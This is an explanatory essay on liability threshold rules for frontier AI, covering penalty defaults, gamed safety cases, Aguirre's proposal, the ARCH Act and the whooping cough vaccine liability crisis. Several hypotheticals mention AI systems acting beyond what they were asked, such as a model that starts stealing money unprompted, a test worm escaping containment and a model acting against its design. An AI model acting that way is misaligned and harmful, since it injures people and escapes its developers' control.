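# Drawbacks of liability-based regulation of AI: chilling effects, gamed safety cases and the limits of penalty defaults

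## How a liability threshold rule is meant to work

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Courts impose it to compensate injured people, and it also gives people and companies a financial reason to take care. A liability threshold rule applies a stricter form of liability once a system, a developer or a harm passes a set line. For artificial intelligence (AI), the line might be the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or the size of the loss. These rules usually target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many include a safe harbor, a condition that lifts some or all of the liability if the developer meets it. In AI the condition is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ARCH Act and Anthony Aguirre's proposal for advanced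 AI are two recent attempts to impose strict liability on frontier developers.

The design is based partly on the idea from accident law that whoever pays for harm will try to prevent it. It is also based on a less obvious idea from contract theory, that people will reveal what they know to escape a sufficiently unpleasant rule. Most objections to liability threshold rules concern how people escape them.

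### Negligence, strict liability, and joint and several liability

Under negligence, people are liable only for harm that results from their failure to take reasonable care. A driver who looks at her phone, misses a red light and hits a cyclist must pay for the injury. If she was driving carefully and the cyclist swerved into her path, she owes nothing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an AI example. Researchers at a company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages millions of machines. The company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

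Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. A firm that stores explosives near a town must pay for windows broken by a blast even if it followed every known precaution.

The two rules differ most in what a careful firm pays. Suppose the best available precautions still leave an expected $10m of damage a year around the explosives store. Under negligence, the neighbours bear that loss, but under strict liability the careful firm pays for all of it and will keep the store there only if the location is worth more than $10m a year to the business. Strict liability therefore affects how much of an activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Courts also don't have to decide what reasonable care would have been, which is attractive in a field where nobody is yet sure.

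Under joint and several liability, each responsible party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then seek shares from the others. If two factories leak solvent into the same well and do $1m of damage, the well's owner can collect the full $1m from either one. If the other factory is bankrupt, the one that paid bears the whole loss. An injury involving AI might have many responsible parties, including the model's developer, a company that adapted the model and the business that offered it to customers.

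### What the law already says

AI developers in the United States are already subject to tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for injury. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a developer owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and a breach of industry safety standards is strong evidence of negligence. Strict liability is less likely to apply. Courts reserve it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, seldom add to the list, and typically do not hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they have already sold. Product liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state, would apply if courts classed AI systems as products. As of May 2024, the most common view was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. The chatbot lawsuits have since tested that view.

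The European Union has moved away from special liability rules for AI. The European Commission formally withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025, according to a February 2026 article from the legal information company Chambers. That leaves, at EU level, a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and imposes strict liability for defective products. A court may presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or when the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act. Several companies may be held jointly and severally liable.

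Neither general American tort law nor the directive sets a threshold of capability, computing power or loss above which liability becomes stricter, so a legislature that wanted one would have to enact it.

One reason to want a liability threshold rule is that tort law lets a court judge a developer's conduct after the harm, when it can examine the facts, so nobody has to write detailed rules in advance for a technology that changes every few months. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that industry may find many courts in many states harder to influence than a single agency. They still regard liability as a supplement, and say they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. A safe harbor complicates their comparison, because if a developer can win an exemption in advance by showing that its system is safe, somebody has to judge that evidence in advance, much as a regulator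 would.

### Penalty defaults in contract law

Contracts always leave something out, and courts fill the gaps with default rules. Many of these rules imitate what the parties would probably have agreed to. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) used the term "penalty defaults" for rules that seem to do the opposite. A penalty default applies unless a party acts, and it is deliberately unwelcome so that the party will reveal information to escape it.

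Their main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill needed a new crankshaft, the carrier delivered it late, and the miller sued for lost profits. The court held that he could not recover them without showing that the carrier knew of the special circumstances. A miller with unusually much to lose would prefer the opposite rule, because he could pay the ordinary price, say nothing, and leave an unsuspecting carrier with the risk. Under the *Hadley* rule, he bears the unusual loss himself if he says nothing, so he will either tell the carrier what a delay would do to him or bargain for an explicit term on damages. In that bargaining, the carrier is almost certain to ask how large the loss could be, so the information comes out either way.

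Scholars dispute whether courts use penalty default rules. Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denied that they do, and Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that such rules exist and should exist. In the same symposium, published in the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, the economist Eric Maskin asked instead whether they have any theoretical rationale. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, notes that major scholars still disagreed about which rules qualify, if any do.

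What judges do in contract cases matters little for AI policy, since a legislature can enact a penalty default whether or not a court has ever applied one. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) raised an earlier and more troublesome objection, that the theory wrongly treats the damages from a breach as certain when they are a matter of chance. A miller who knows that a late delivery will cost him a fortune has good reason to say so, but one who faces only a small chance of a very large loss may prefer to keep quiet and keep paying the same price as everybody else, because speaking up marks him as a bad risk. An AI developer that privately suspects a small chance of disaster seems more like the second miller.

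### Karkkainen's extension to regulation

The law professor Bradley Karkkainen carried the idea from contracts into environmental law. In *Framing Rules*, Karkkainen (2008) starts from a problem he calls the "information bottleneck". The law presumes that an activity is allowed, so an agency that wants to restrict it must justify the restriction with scientific and technical data and explain why it chose this restriction over the alternatives. A court may review the explanation. In his account, the companies concerned often hold the best data, or could produce it most easily, but have little reason to help. They can decline to produce the data, release only the favourable part, or slow the agency down with a "blizzard" of material. Once a rule is in place, they also have little reason to look for new findings, which might reopen the matter and raise costs. He points out that the US Environmental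 Protection Agency (EPA) had 82,000 synthetic chemicals in its inventory and that only a small fraction had ever gone through even rudimentary toxicity screening.

AI regulators are likely to have the same difficulty. A developer knows what it put into a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong in them, while an outside agency knows only what the developer chooses to publish and what the agency can find out itself.

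*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) defines a regulatory penalty default as a harsh default rule that a company can avoid by voluntarily producing an acceptable alternative. To get the alternative approved, the company has to disclose what it knows. It may also have to do new research, which is useful where the company is the party best placed to do it. If the default takes effect on a fixed date, the company has to act before then, so delay now harms the company instead of helping it.

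His cleanest success is a law on hazardous waste. The EPA had spent about a decade failing to write standards for treating such waste. In 1984 Congress set dates on which it would become illegal to put one category of waste after another into landfills, unless the waste met treatment standards that the EPA had still to write. The agency then met its deadline for every category. Waste companies, which faced a ban if it did not, had strong incentives to supply the information it needed and to stay out of its way. (The threat here fell on the agency as well as on industry, and a rule aimed at AI developers alone would lack half of that pressure.)

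Karkkainen says the alternative should ideally achieve results at least as good as compliance with the default would have. If it does worse, the exemption just weakens the law. A company must also believe that the default will apply to it. The Clean Air Act shows how that belief can erode. Under the act, each state writes its own plan for meeting national air quality standards, and the EPA must impose a federal plan on any state that fails to produce an acceptable one. The great majority of states wrote plans, and Karkkainen counts the scheme a moderate success. Critics replied that the EPA never had the staff or money to take over if many states refused, so the threat was weaker than it looked.

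Someone also has to check what happens after approval. Karkkainen's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, under which a federal agency must write a long and costly environmental impact statement before any project with significant effects. Agencies learned to avoid writing one by promising measures that would keep a project's effects below the threshold of significance. He thinks this often did some good, perhaps more than the statements themselves. But the act does not clearly oblige an agency to keep its promises, and agencies do not typically check afterwards whether the measures worked. He proposes monitoring the results, with a duty to adjust the measures if they fail.

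Finally, it helps if everyone can tell when the default applies. A state's air quality plan has to meet numerical targets for each pollutant, which gives the EPA an objective test. Even so, the EPA's review rested mainly on data and forecasts supplied by the states, which had both the opportunity and a motive to make their forecasts too optimistic. Measuring sulphur dioxide in the air a few years later can at least show that a forecast was wrong. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a general-purpose AI model is "acceptably safe", so whoever reviews a safety case has to weigh an argument written by a party trying to avoid the default.

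Karkkainen grants that the line between a principled penalty default and "outright regulatory extortion" is a fine one. In his earlier article, *Adaptive Ecosystem Management* (2003), he also concedes that the analogy with contract law is inexact, because contract default rules fill gaps between parties who are mostly free to write their own terms. Another difference, which seems important for AI, is that the carrier who hears the miller's disclosure is about to risk his own money and will question it accordingly, whereas an official who approves a safety case bears no loss if it proves wrong. The loss falls on the people who might be injured, who have no part in the approval.

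### The firm's choices

A developer that crosses the threshold has four options. It can stop the activity, by withdrawing the system or never releasing it. It can continue and bear the default liability. It can earn the exemption by doing the safety work and documenting it. Or it can try to get the exemption with a padded safety case, one that is long and well presented but has little real testing behind it.

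The rule works as intended if a developer with a safe system earns the exemption honestly, and a developer that cannot make its system safe either stops or pays for the harm. Whether developers will do this depends on what each choice costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that expected liability under the default is $400m and an honest safety case costs $150m. A padded one costs $20m to write, but there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it and the firm pays a $500m penalty.

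| Choice | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Stop the activity | The profit it gives up |
| Bear the default liability | $400m |
| File an honest safety case | $150m |
| File a padded safety case | $20m + (10% × $500m) = $70m |

A firm that looks only at cost will pad. If *p* is the chance of detection, padding has an expected cost of 20 + 500*p* million dollars, compared with 150 million for honesty. Honesty is therefore cheaper only when *p* is greater than 130/500, or 26%.

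The $400m does not appear in that calculation. Doubling the default liability to $800m would give firms a stronger reason to seek the exemption, but not to deserve it. Their incentive to be honest depends on the difference in cost between the two kinds of safety case, the penalty for dishonesty and the chance of getting caught.

A legislature could change any of these. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.3bn to make an honest safety case cheaper than a padded one, and a penalty of that size only deters a firm that could pay it. Alternatively, an honest safety case would have to cost less than $70m. A more promising change is to cancel the exemption when padding is detected, so that the firm owes the $400m of default liability on top of the penalty. Being caught would then cost the firm $900m, and the chance of detection needed to make honesty cheaper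 would fall to a little over 14%. The harshness of the default would then affect whether the firm is honest, though in the example the firm still pads its safety case because the chance of detection is only 10%.

Because firms can also choose to stop, the rule can drive a more scrupulous firm out of the market and leave a less scrupulous one in it. Suppose the system would earn a firm $100m before any of these costs. A firm willing to pad spends $70m and stays. A firm that insists on doing the work properly would have to spend $150m, so it withdraws.

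Real firms have more reason to be honest than the table suggests. Honest safety work may prevent accidents that would have led to lost customers as well as damages, engineers may refuse to sign a document they know has little substance, and an accident may expose a padded safety case that no reviewer caught. The example can't show how much these incentives matter, which would have to be measured in real firms.

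Each of the main objections to liability threshold rules describes a way one of these choices can go wrong. A firm may stop when it should have carried on, because it is liable by default for the harm its system does to outsiders but earns nothing from the externalized benefit, the value that the activity creates for people who do not pay the firm for it. A firm may also accept the default too readily. This can happen when it is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe, or when it can pass the cost on. Boardman observes that insurers have only an "anemic" incentive to escape a penalty when it falls equally on their competitors and the buyer ultimately pays.

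Developers that want the exemption may gain influence over what counts as a good enough safety case. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a rule or a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. And if padding a safety case is easy and seldom detected, the rule will produce documentation theatre, which is safety paperwork that satisfies a reviewer but has little effect on what anyone builds or does.

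## Two proposals for strict liability on frontier AI

Aguirre's scheme and the ARCH Act would both impose strict, joint and several liability on frontier developers. Aguirre's scheme applies to a particular kind of system, and a developer can avoid liability by showing that its system is safe. Under the ARCH Act, liability depends mainly on how much harm is done, and there is no safe harbor.

### Aguirre's scheme

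Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they can control it. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. An autonomous system can carry out long tasks with little human oversight. A general system can do many kinds of work, including work nobody specifically trained it for. An intelligent system, in his sense, performs as well as human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and he classes GPT-4, a model from 2023, as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

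Anyone who created or operated a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm it caused. Executives and directors would also be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre wants personal liability because he expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to companies of this size.

A developer could return to ordinary negligence liability by making a safety case that its system is weak, narrow or passive. It could also do so by guaranteeing that the system is safe, secure and controllable, based on a mathematical proof or on a risk analysis that finds a negligible level of expected harm. A government agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, would have to approve the safety case. Systems that used little computing power would qualify on credible estimates alone. The limit for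 this last safe harbor would be 10²⁶ operations or less, compared with the hard cap of 10²⁷ on training that Aguirre separately proposes.

The scheme is therefore a penalty default with a partial exemption. A developer with an approved safety case would still owe damages if it had been careless, which limits the consequences of a mistaken approval.

Judges could also order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangered the public. Aguirre includes these injunctions in case the threat of liability is not enough. He hopes it will be, and that companies will "simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. He would count a rule that frightened every company away from AGI as a success. He wants to protect the market for less dangerous tools, which is the purpose of the safe harbors.

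He does not think liability can do this for long, and writes that it is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk. He proposes it because legislatures could enact it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Once regulators had written proper safety rules, complying with them would become the safe harbor.

The categories may be hard to apply. Aguirre concedes that developers who push one of the three properties very hard tend to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be difficult to build without making it easy to turn into an autonomous one. His definition of "passive" requires a system to stay passive even after modest modification, so a developer would have to show what happens when a customer connects its model to software that lets it act. Frontier developers now sell models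 to work as agents, so few of their leading products would qualify for this exemption. Aguirre would also have groups of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, develop the standards for granting safe harbors, which means developers who want the exemption would help write the test for it.

### The clauses of the ARCH Act

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act is a model bill for American state legislatures. Alex Tsalidis published it for the Future of Life Institute on 24 July 2026, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. Under the bill, developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, and the developer is strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. It is no defence that the model acted on its own or contrary to its design.

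Liability falls on a "frontier AI developer", defined as a company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model and has carried out or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The 10²⁶ figure is in square brackets, which leaves each state free to choose its own threshold.

Harm is catastrophic if it meets any of four criteria: 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1bn in property damage, or "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The deaths or injuries can come from one event, or from everything a single developer's models do over any twelve months. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. Disruption has no numerical threshold.

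Because the bill counts deaths over twelve months, it covers gradual harm as well as disasters. If a company's models have 500 million users and their bad medical advice kills one user in five million over a year, the company is strictly liable for all 100 deaths, even though no single event looks like a catastrophe.

Frontier developers that contributed to the same model are jointly and severally liable, and their shares depend on how much each contributed to the harm.

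The bill has a separate clause for developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can copy and alter it. These developers are strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the released model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release. It is unclear how this fits with the general rule, which covers catastrophic harm whether or not it is foreseeable and has no five-year limit. If the clause replaces the general rule, developers who release their weights face less liability than those who keep them private, even though a released model can't be recalled. If it only adds to the general rule, the five-year limit has little effect on liability for the released model itself.

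The bill exempts almost everyone downstream, as long as they do not share management with the developer. The exemption covers businesses that offer the model to customers, companies that build it into products, resellers, cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, universities and users. A developer also cannot pass the cost on by contract, because the bill would void any clause requiring a customer to cover the developer's liability under it.

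These exemptions protect small companies, but they also make the developer pay for other people's carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a university that adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, does the work negligently and harms a patient. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. If mistakes like these killed 100 patients, the ARCH Act would probably make the developer pay for all the deaths. The families could still sue the university for negligence, which would give it some reason to be careful, but they would have little need to when they could collect from the developer without proving fault.

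### What the bill gives up by having no safe harbor

The bill has no safe harbor, so a frontier developer can only stop or bear the liability. That removes any reason to write a padded safety case, which is an advantage over Aguirre's scheme. But it also means that the bill deters without giving a developer any reason to show a regulator its test results, and the bill does not require it to do so.

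Lawsuits might also reveal less under strict liability. Under negligence, claimants have to find out which tests the company skipped and which warnings it ignored, and Ramakrishnan points out that such investigations have helped to expose dangerous products in other industries. If claimants can win without proving fault, they have less reason to investigate. He does not think this justifies making it harder for victims of an obvious malfunction to win compensation, partly because evidence of bad conduct can still increase the damages. But he expects any kind of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well.

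### Which models count as "frontier"

To count as frontier AI under the bill, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing harm on the scale of the four lines. The second condition is easy to apply after a catastrophe, because a model that has caused such harm was evidently capable of it, but it may be impossible to apply beforehand. A developer might test a model for months, find nothing alarming, and learn only after people had died that it was a frontier model under the bill.

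The bill can still compensate victims despite this uncertainty, since nobody owes anything until the harm has happened. The uncertainty may even encourage caution, because a developer that can't rule out a catastrophe has to allow for one. But it makes planning harder for those who must decide in advance, such as an insurer setting a premium or a company deciding how much to spend on safety before a release.

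The bill also repeatedly refers to a "high-capability AI model" without defining the term. It says that a tool built for a single task is not a high-capability AI model, but liability attaches to frontier AI models, so this sentence does not clearly exclude anything. The requirement of two areas of thought probably excludes most such tools anyway. The missing definition matters more for open weights, where the special five-year liability applies only to high-capability models. A court might treat the two terms as equivalent, though a defendant facing a billion-dollar claim would argue that they are not. A legislature could fix this by adding a definition.

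The bill applies the 10²⁶ test to the developer, but a two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute, also titled *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), presents it as a test of the model. If a company has passed 10²⁶ operations once, the bill also covers its smaller models that are capable of catastrophe, while the summary suggests that those models are exempt.

The bill's version is harder to evade, but it doesn't cover every developer of a capable model. Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can transfer much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the computation. A company that has never passed 10²⁶ could therefore distil a rival's model and owe nothing under the bill. The rival could still be liable, because its responsibility extends to models that others distil from its own, unless its contribution was too remote.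 On its face, the clause applies even if the rival never gave permission.

### How compute thresholds age

Legislatures like computing power as a test because it is measurable and developers can estimate it before training starts. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) defends the test on these grounds, but only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The ARCH Act relies on it more heavily, perhaps too heavily, by using it to help decide who pays for a catastrophe.

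One reason for their caution is that developers keep improving models after the main training run. Pistillo and colleagues report that current methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the bill's figure, might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 6×10²⁶. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they let developers match the previous year's models with less computation. When the article appeared, no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4, but developers have since passed that figure.

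In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, add examples of designs that need less computation. One is Griffin, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much data. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that developers may train a model up to the threshold and then stop, which could leave it more prone to error than if they had completed the training. They give no example of a company doing this. Under the ARCH Act, stopping there would help only companies that had never crossed the threshold, because the test is whether a developer has ever carried out a run that large.

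A company near the threshold might have an easier way to stay below it. The bill refers to "a training run", but developers usually train a model in several stages, so a company could argue that each stage was a separate run and that none exceeded 10²⁶. Aguirre's counting method is much stricter. It adds up the computation used for data preparation, the main training and later fine-tuning, and for a distilled model it also includes the computation that went into the larger model it was distilled from.

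Laws usually deal with an ageing threshold by letting somebody revise it. The European Commission can amend the EU AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ and can also extend the rules to dangerous models below it. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶, but a state department must assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition is still accurate. New York's law uses 10²⁶ together with a training cost above $100m, and it also covers models distilled from those above the threshold. The ARCH Act has no procedure for revision, so once a state had filled in the brackets, its legislature would have to amend the law to change the number.

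### Lines between capabilities

A legislature could avoid counting operations by imposing strict liability on particular dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan argues that this would bring back the judgments that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. His example is a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself. Even if everyone agreed that this ability is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide about a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and then about one that can find flaws only in simple code. He sees no natural boundary between these abilities. They differ in how much harm a reasonable person would expect from releasing the model, and so in how good a reason the developer needs for releasing it, both of which a court applying negligence would consider directly.

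The case for release may also grow stronger over time. Once many models can find flaws in software, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. A rule that doesn't account for such public benefits will discourage useful releases.

Ramakrishnan's objection is a serious problem for Aguirre's scheme, in which a reviewer has to decide whether a system is passive, narrow or controllable enough. One possible reply is that a legislature can make the judgment once for everybody, as a speed limit saves courts from deciding how fast was too fast on each road. But a speed limit works because drivers can check their speed on a speedometer, and nothing comparable measures autonomy or controllability.

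This objection is weaker against the ARCH Act, because deaths and dollar losses are easy to count. But a court would still have to decide whether an injury was "substantial" and whether a disruption was "significant". The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face killed nobody, so whether it qualified would probably depend on whether such a platform is critical infrastructure.

### The hundredth death

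Defining a catastrophe by the amount of harm also creates an abrupt cutoff. An accident that killed 99 people, seriously injured another 400 and destroyed exactly $1bn of property would not count as catastrophic under the bill unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure. The victims' families would have to rely on ordinary tort law. If one more person died, the developer would be strictly liable for all the harm.

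Some invented figures show how much could depend on the 100th death. Suppose damages are $10m per death and, without the bill, claimants have a 20% chance of proving negligence. The expected cost of 99 deaths is then 99 × $10m × 20%, or $198m, while the cost of 100 deaths is the full $1bn.

| Chance of proving negligence | Expected cost of 99 deaths | Cost of 100 deaths | Added by the hundredth death |
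|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $198m | $1,000m | $802m |
| 50% | $495m | $1,000m | $505m |
| 80% | $792m | $1,000m | $208m |

At a 20% chance, each of the first 99 deaths adds $2m to the developer's expected bill, and the 100th adds $802m. Both sides would therefore fight over whether the model's advice killed a particular patient or his illness would have killed him anyway, and whether he died within the same twelve months as the others. An expert witness who could shift the probability that the 100th death counts by ten percentage points would be worth about $80m to the side that hired her.

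The jump also gives a developer reason to settle early as deaths accumulate over a year, and gives claimants reason to wait and see whether the total reaches 100. The bill has no rule on whether a death still counts toward the total after the family has settled.

It also distorts precautions. With the same figures, a safety measure that would reduce an accident's death toll from 110 to 95 lowers the developer's expected liability by $910m. A measure that would reduce the toll from 95 to 80 would also save 15 lives, but it lowers expected liability by only $30m.

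Under Aguirre's scheme, a covered developer is strictly liable from the first injury, so there is no such jump. Liability instead changes sharply when the reviewer approves the safety case. For an accident with 99 deaths, a developer without a safe harbor would owe $990m, and one with an approved safety case would expect to pay $198m. Approval would be worth $792m in that accident alone, so the dispute would take place before release, in front of the reviewer.

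### The case for the bill

The bill's defenders can answer some of these objections. The Future of Life Institute stresses that liability falls only on the few companies that train or control the largest models, not on startups, university researchers or businesses that use the models. That is right for most such businesses. The institute also points out that negligence, product liability and other existing claims remain available. The families of 99 victims would be no worse off than if the bill had never passed, so an arbitrary cutoff does less harm than it would in a law that took claims away.

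The law professor Gabriel Weil makes another argument for strict liability. As Ramakrishnan describes it, negligence concerns precautions, so if a model does something that current science could not have predicted or prevented, there is no reasonable precaution for a court to say the developer should have taken, and the victims get nothing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. Courts have accepted, for example, that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself against a claim over a misbehaving model by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. His account of the law is convincing, but it leaves juries to decide whether a company was right to release a frontier model at all, which is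 much harder than deciding whether it skipped a test.

The institute's most persuasive reason is that victims of a catastrophe would have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory they can't see, which it calls "an impossible burden". Ramakrishnan agrees that proof can be unfairly expensive but thinks negligence law can solve the problem. If a model plainly malfunctions, a court could let the jury infer that the developer was careless, or even make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. This would work well for a model that started stealing money without being asked to. It seems less suited to the institute's leading example, in which somebody uses a model to help develop a biological weapon. The model may have done what its user asked, and a jury would have to decide whether the failure of its safeguards was a malfunction or a risk the developer had reasonably accepted.

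The idea would help no one until courts adopted it. If they did, and it raised the chance of proving negligence from 20% to 80%, the hundredth death in the example would add $208m to the developer's liability instead of $802m. Victims would then have most of what the ARCH Act offers, without a threshold.

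## Vaccines and medical implants: liability that drove out useful products

Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer would have to bear the liability or stop. American makers of the whooping cough vaccine faced much the same choice in the early 1980s, and two of the three stopped selling it. A few years later, companies that made plastics for medical implants also decided the business was not worth the lawsuits. Both episodes support the objection that liability can drive out products that do far more good than harm. The vaccine is an imperfect example, though, because the law at the time was not quite strict liability, and the vaccine did not cause the injuries that frightened people most.

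### The whooping cough vaccine

In the 1970s American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP. The pertussis part contained whole bacterial cells and could cause fevers that brought on seizures. In 1974 a study described 36 children with severe neurological complications after the vaccine. Vaccination rates in Britain then fell rapidly, and the first of three major whooping cough epidemics followed, according to the review article *Vaccine Hesitancy*. In 1982 an American television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, alleged that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage, although nobody had demonstrated any long-term effects. The US Department of Health and Human Services now says, in *Why is there a National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, that the seizures led many people to wrongly blame the vaccine for neurological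 problems.

Claimants filed only nine product liability suits against DTP vaccine makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Lederle Laboratories, a DTP maker, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a lower figure from an article by Hinman. Claimants in the 1984 suits asked for $1.3bn, more than 20 times the value of that year's DTP sales. Lederle's estimate covered everything it might owe, while Hinman's figure covered only one year's suits. Neither figure measures what courts awarded, but companies had to decide whether to stay in the market before they knew those amounts.

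Three companies sold pertussis vaccine in May 1983. In June 1984 Wyeth announced that it would stop, citing its exposure to liability, the cost of litigation and the difficulty of getting affordable insurance. The same month Connaught, which could not get affordable insurance either, said that it would fill only its existing contracts, which left Lederle to supply the rest of the market. Then some of Lederle's batches failed the company's own quality checks, and in December federal health officials announced that a shortage would begin in January 1985. According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), officials asked doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses until supplies recovered. The government had started to stockpile childhood vaccines but had no pertussis vaccine in reserve, because an interruption had seemed less likely with three makers.

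Wyeth and Connaught kept making the vaccine, but for some months only one company in the country was willing to sell it. Wyeth agreed to supply vaccine for Lederle to sell under Lederle's label. Connaught told Congress that it would sell the vaccine if the government protected it from liability, and it resumed distribution once it found insurance.

Representative Henry Waxman said at a congressional hearing that the vaccine's price had risen 700% in one year and 2,000% in two, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Lederle was charging $2.80 for a dose that cost 20 cents to make, and an executive put liability at 30 to 40% of sales. That is 84 cents to $1.12 a dose, which is four to six times the production cost but less than half of the price rise. The executive also cited research and the cost of expansion, and Lederle had less competition than before.

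### What the law required of vaccine makers

In these suits, a maker was strictly liable only for a defective vaccine, such as a batch contaminated with live virus. The National Research Council explains that a properly made vaccine with unavoidable side effects did not count as defective if the maker adequately warned of them.

Courts did not always apply the rule as vaccine makers expected. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held Wyeth liable to a girl who developed polio after receiving its polio vaccine at a county clinic. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but the court held that it should have made sure the warning reached her parents. Experts testified that she had probably caught a naturally occurring strain. Polio was also spreading in the area, so a warning would probably not have changed her parents' decision. The National Research Council suggested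 that a sceptical lawyer could conclude from such cases that manufacturers were "going to pay, one way or the other."

The vaccine crisis is therefore weak evidence for preferring negligence to strict liability. A lenient rule can frighten a company as much as a harsh one if juries apply it unpredictably. Neither rule should make a company pay for an injury its product didn't cause, but much of the threat to DTP makers came from the difficulty of telling which injuries the vaccine had caused. Courts will have similar trouble deciding whether a chatbot's advice caused a death.

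An earlier vaccine programme shows that a company's fear of liability can far exceed the eventual cost. In 1976 the government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Manufacturers could not get insurance at an acceptable price and refused to carry the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety testing. Congress agreed that claimants would sue the United States instead. More than 45 million people received the vaccine, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralytic illness that nobody had expected. By the end of 1983 the government had paid claimants more than $73m, less than $2 for each person vaccinated. An insurer could easily have covered that if it had known the figure in advance. Insurers have even less experience with new AI systems.

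### The 1986 Act

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a family that believes a vaccine injured their child must apply to a federal court before suing the maker. An official there normally decides the claim within 240 days. A published table lists each vaccine's known side effects and how soon they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it shows that something else caused it. The family does not have to prove that the maker did anything wrong. A tax on every dose funds the payments.

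Families who reject the vaccine court's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but not over unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that the company made properly and sold with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule also bars any claim that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

After the act took effect, Pink Sheet reported that Lederle had cut its price from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and that the tax added $4.56. The tax therefore made up nearly half of the $9.97 total, a larger share than Lederle had attributed to liability before the act. The company still credited its price cuts to the compensation programme and the decline in lawsuits. A manufacturer can probably plan for a known tax on each dose much more easily than for a small chance of ruin.

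The market recovered after Congress intervened. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines reached the market. Successful claims are rare. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* reports that between 2006 and 2023 the fund compensated just over 10,000 people for more than 5 billion doses, or one or two people per million doses.

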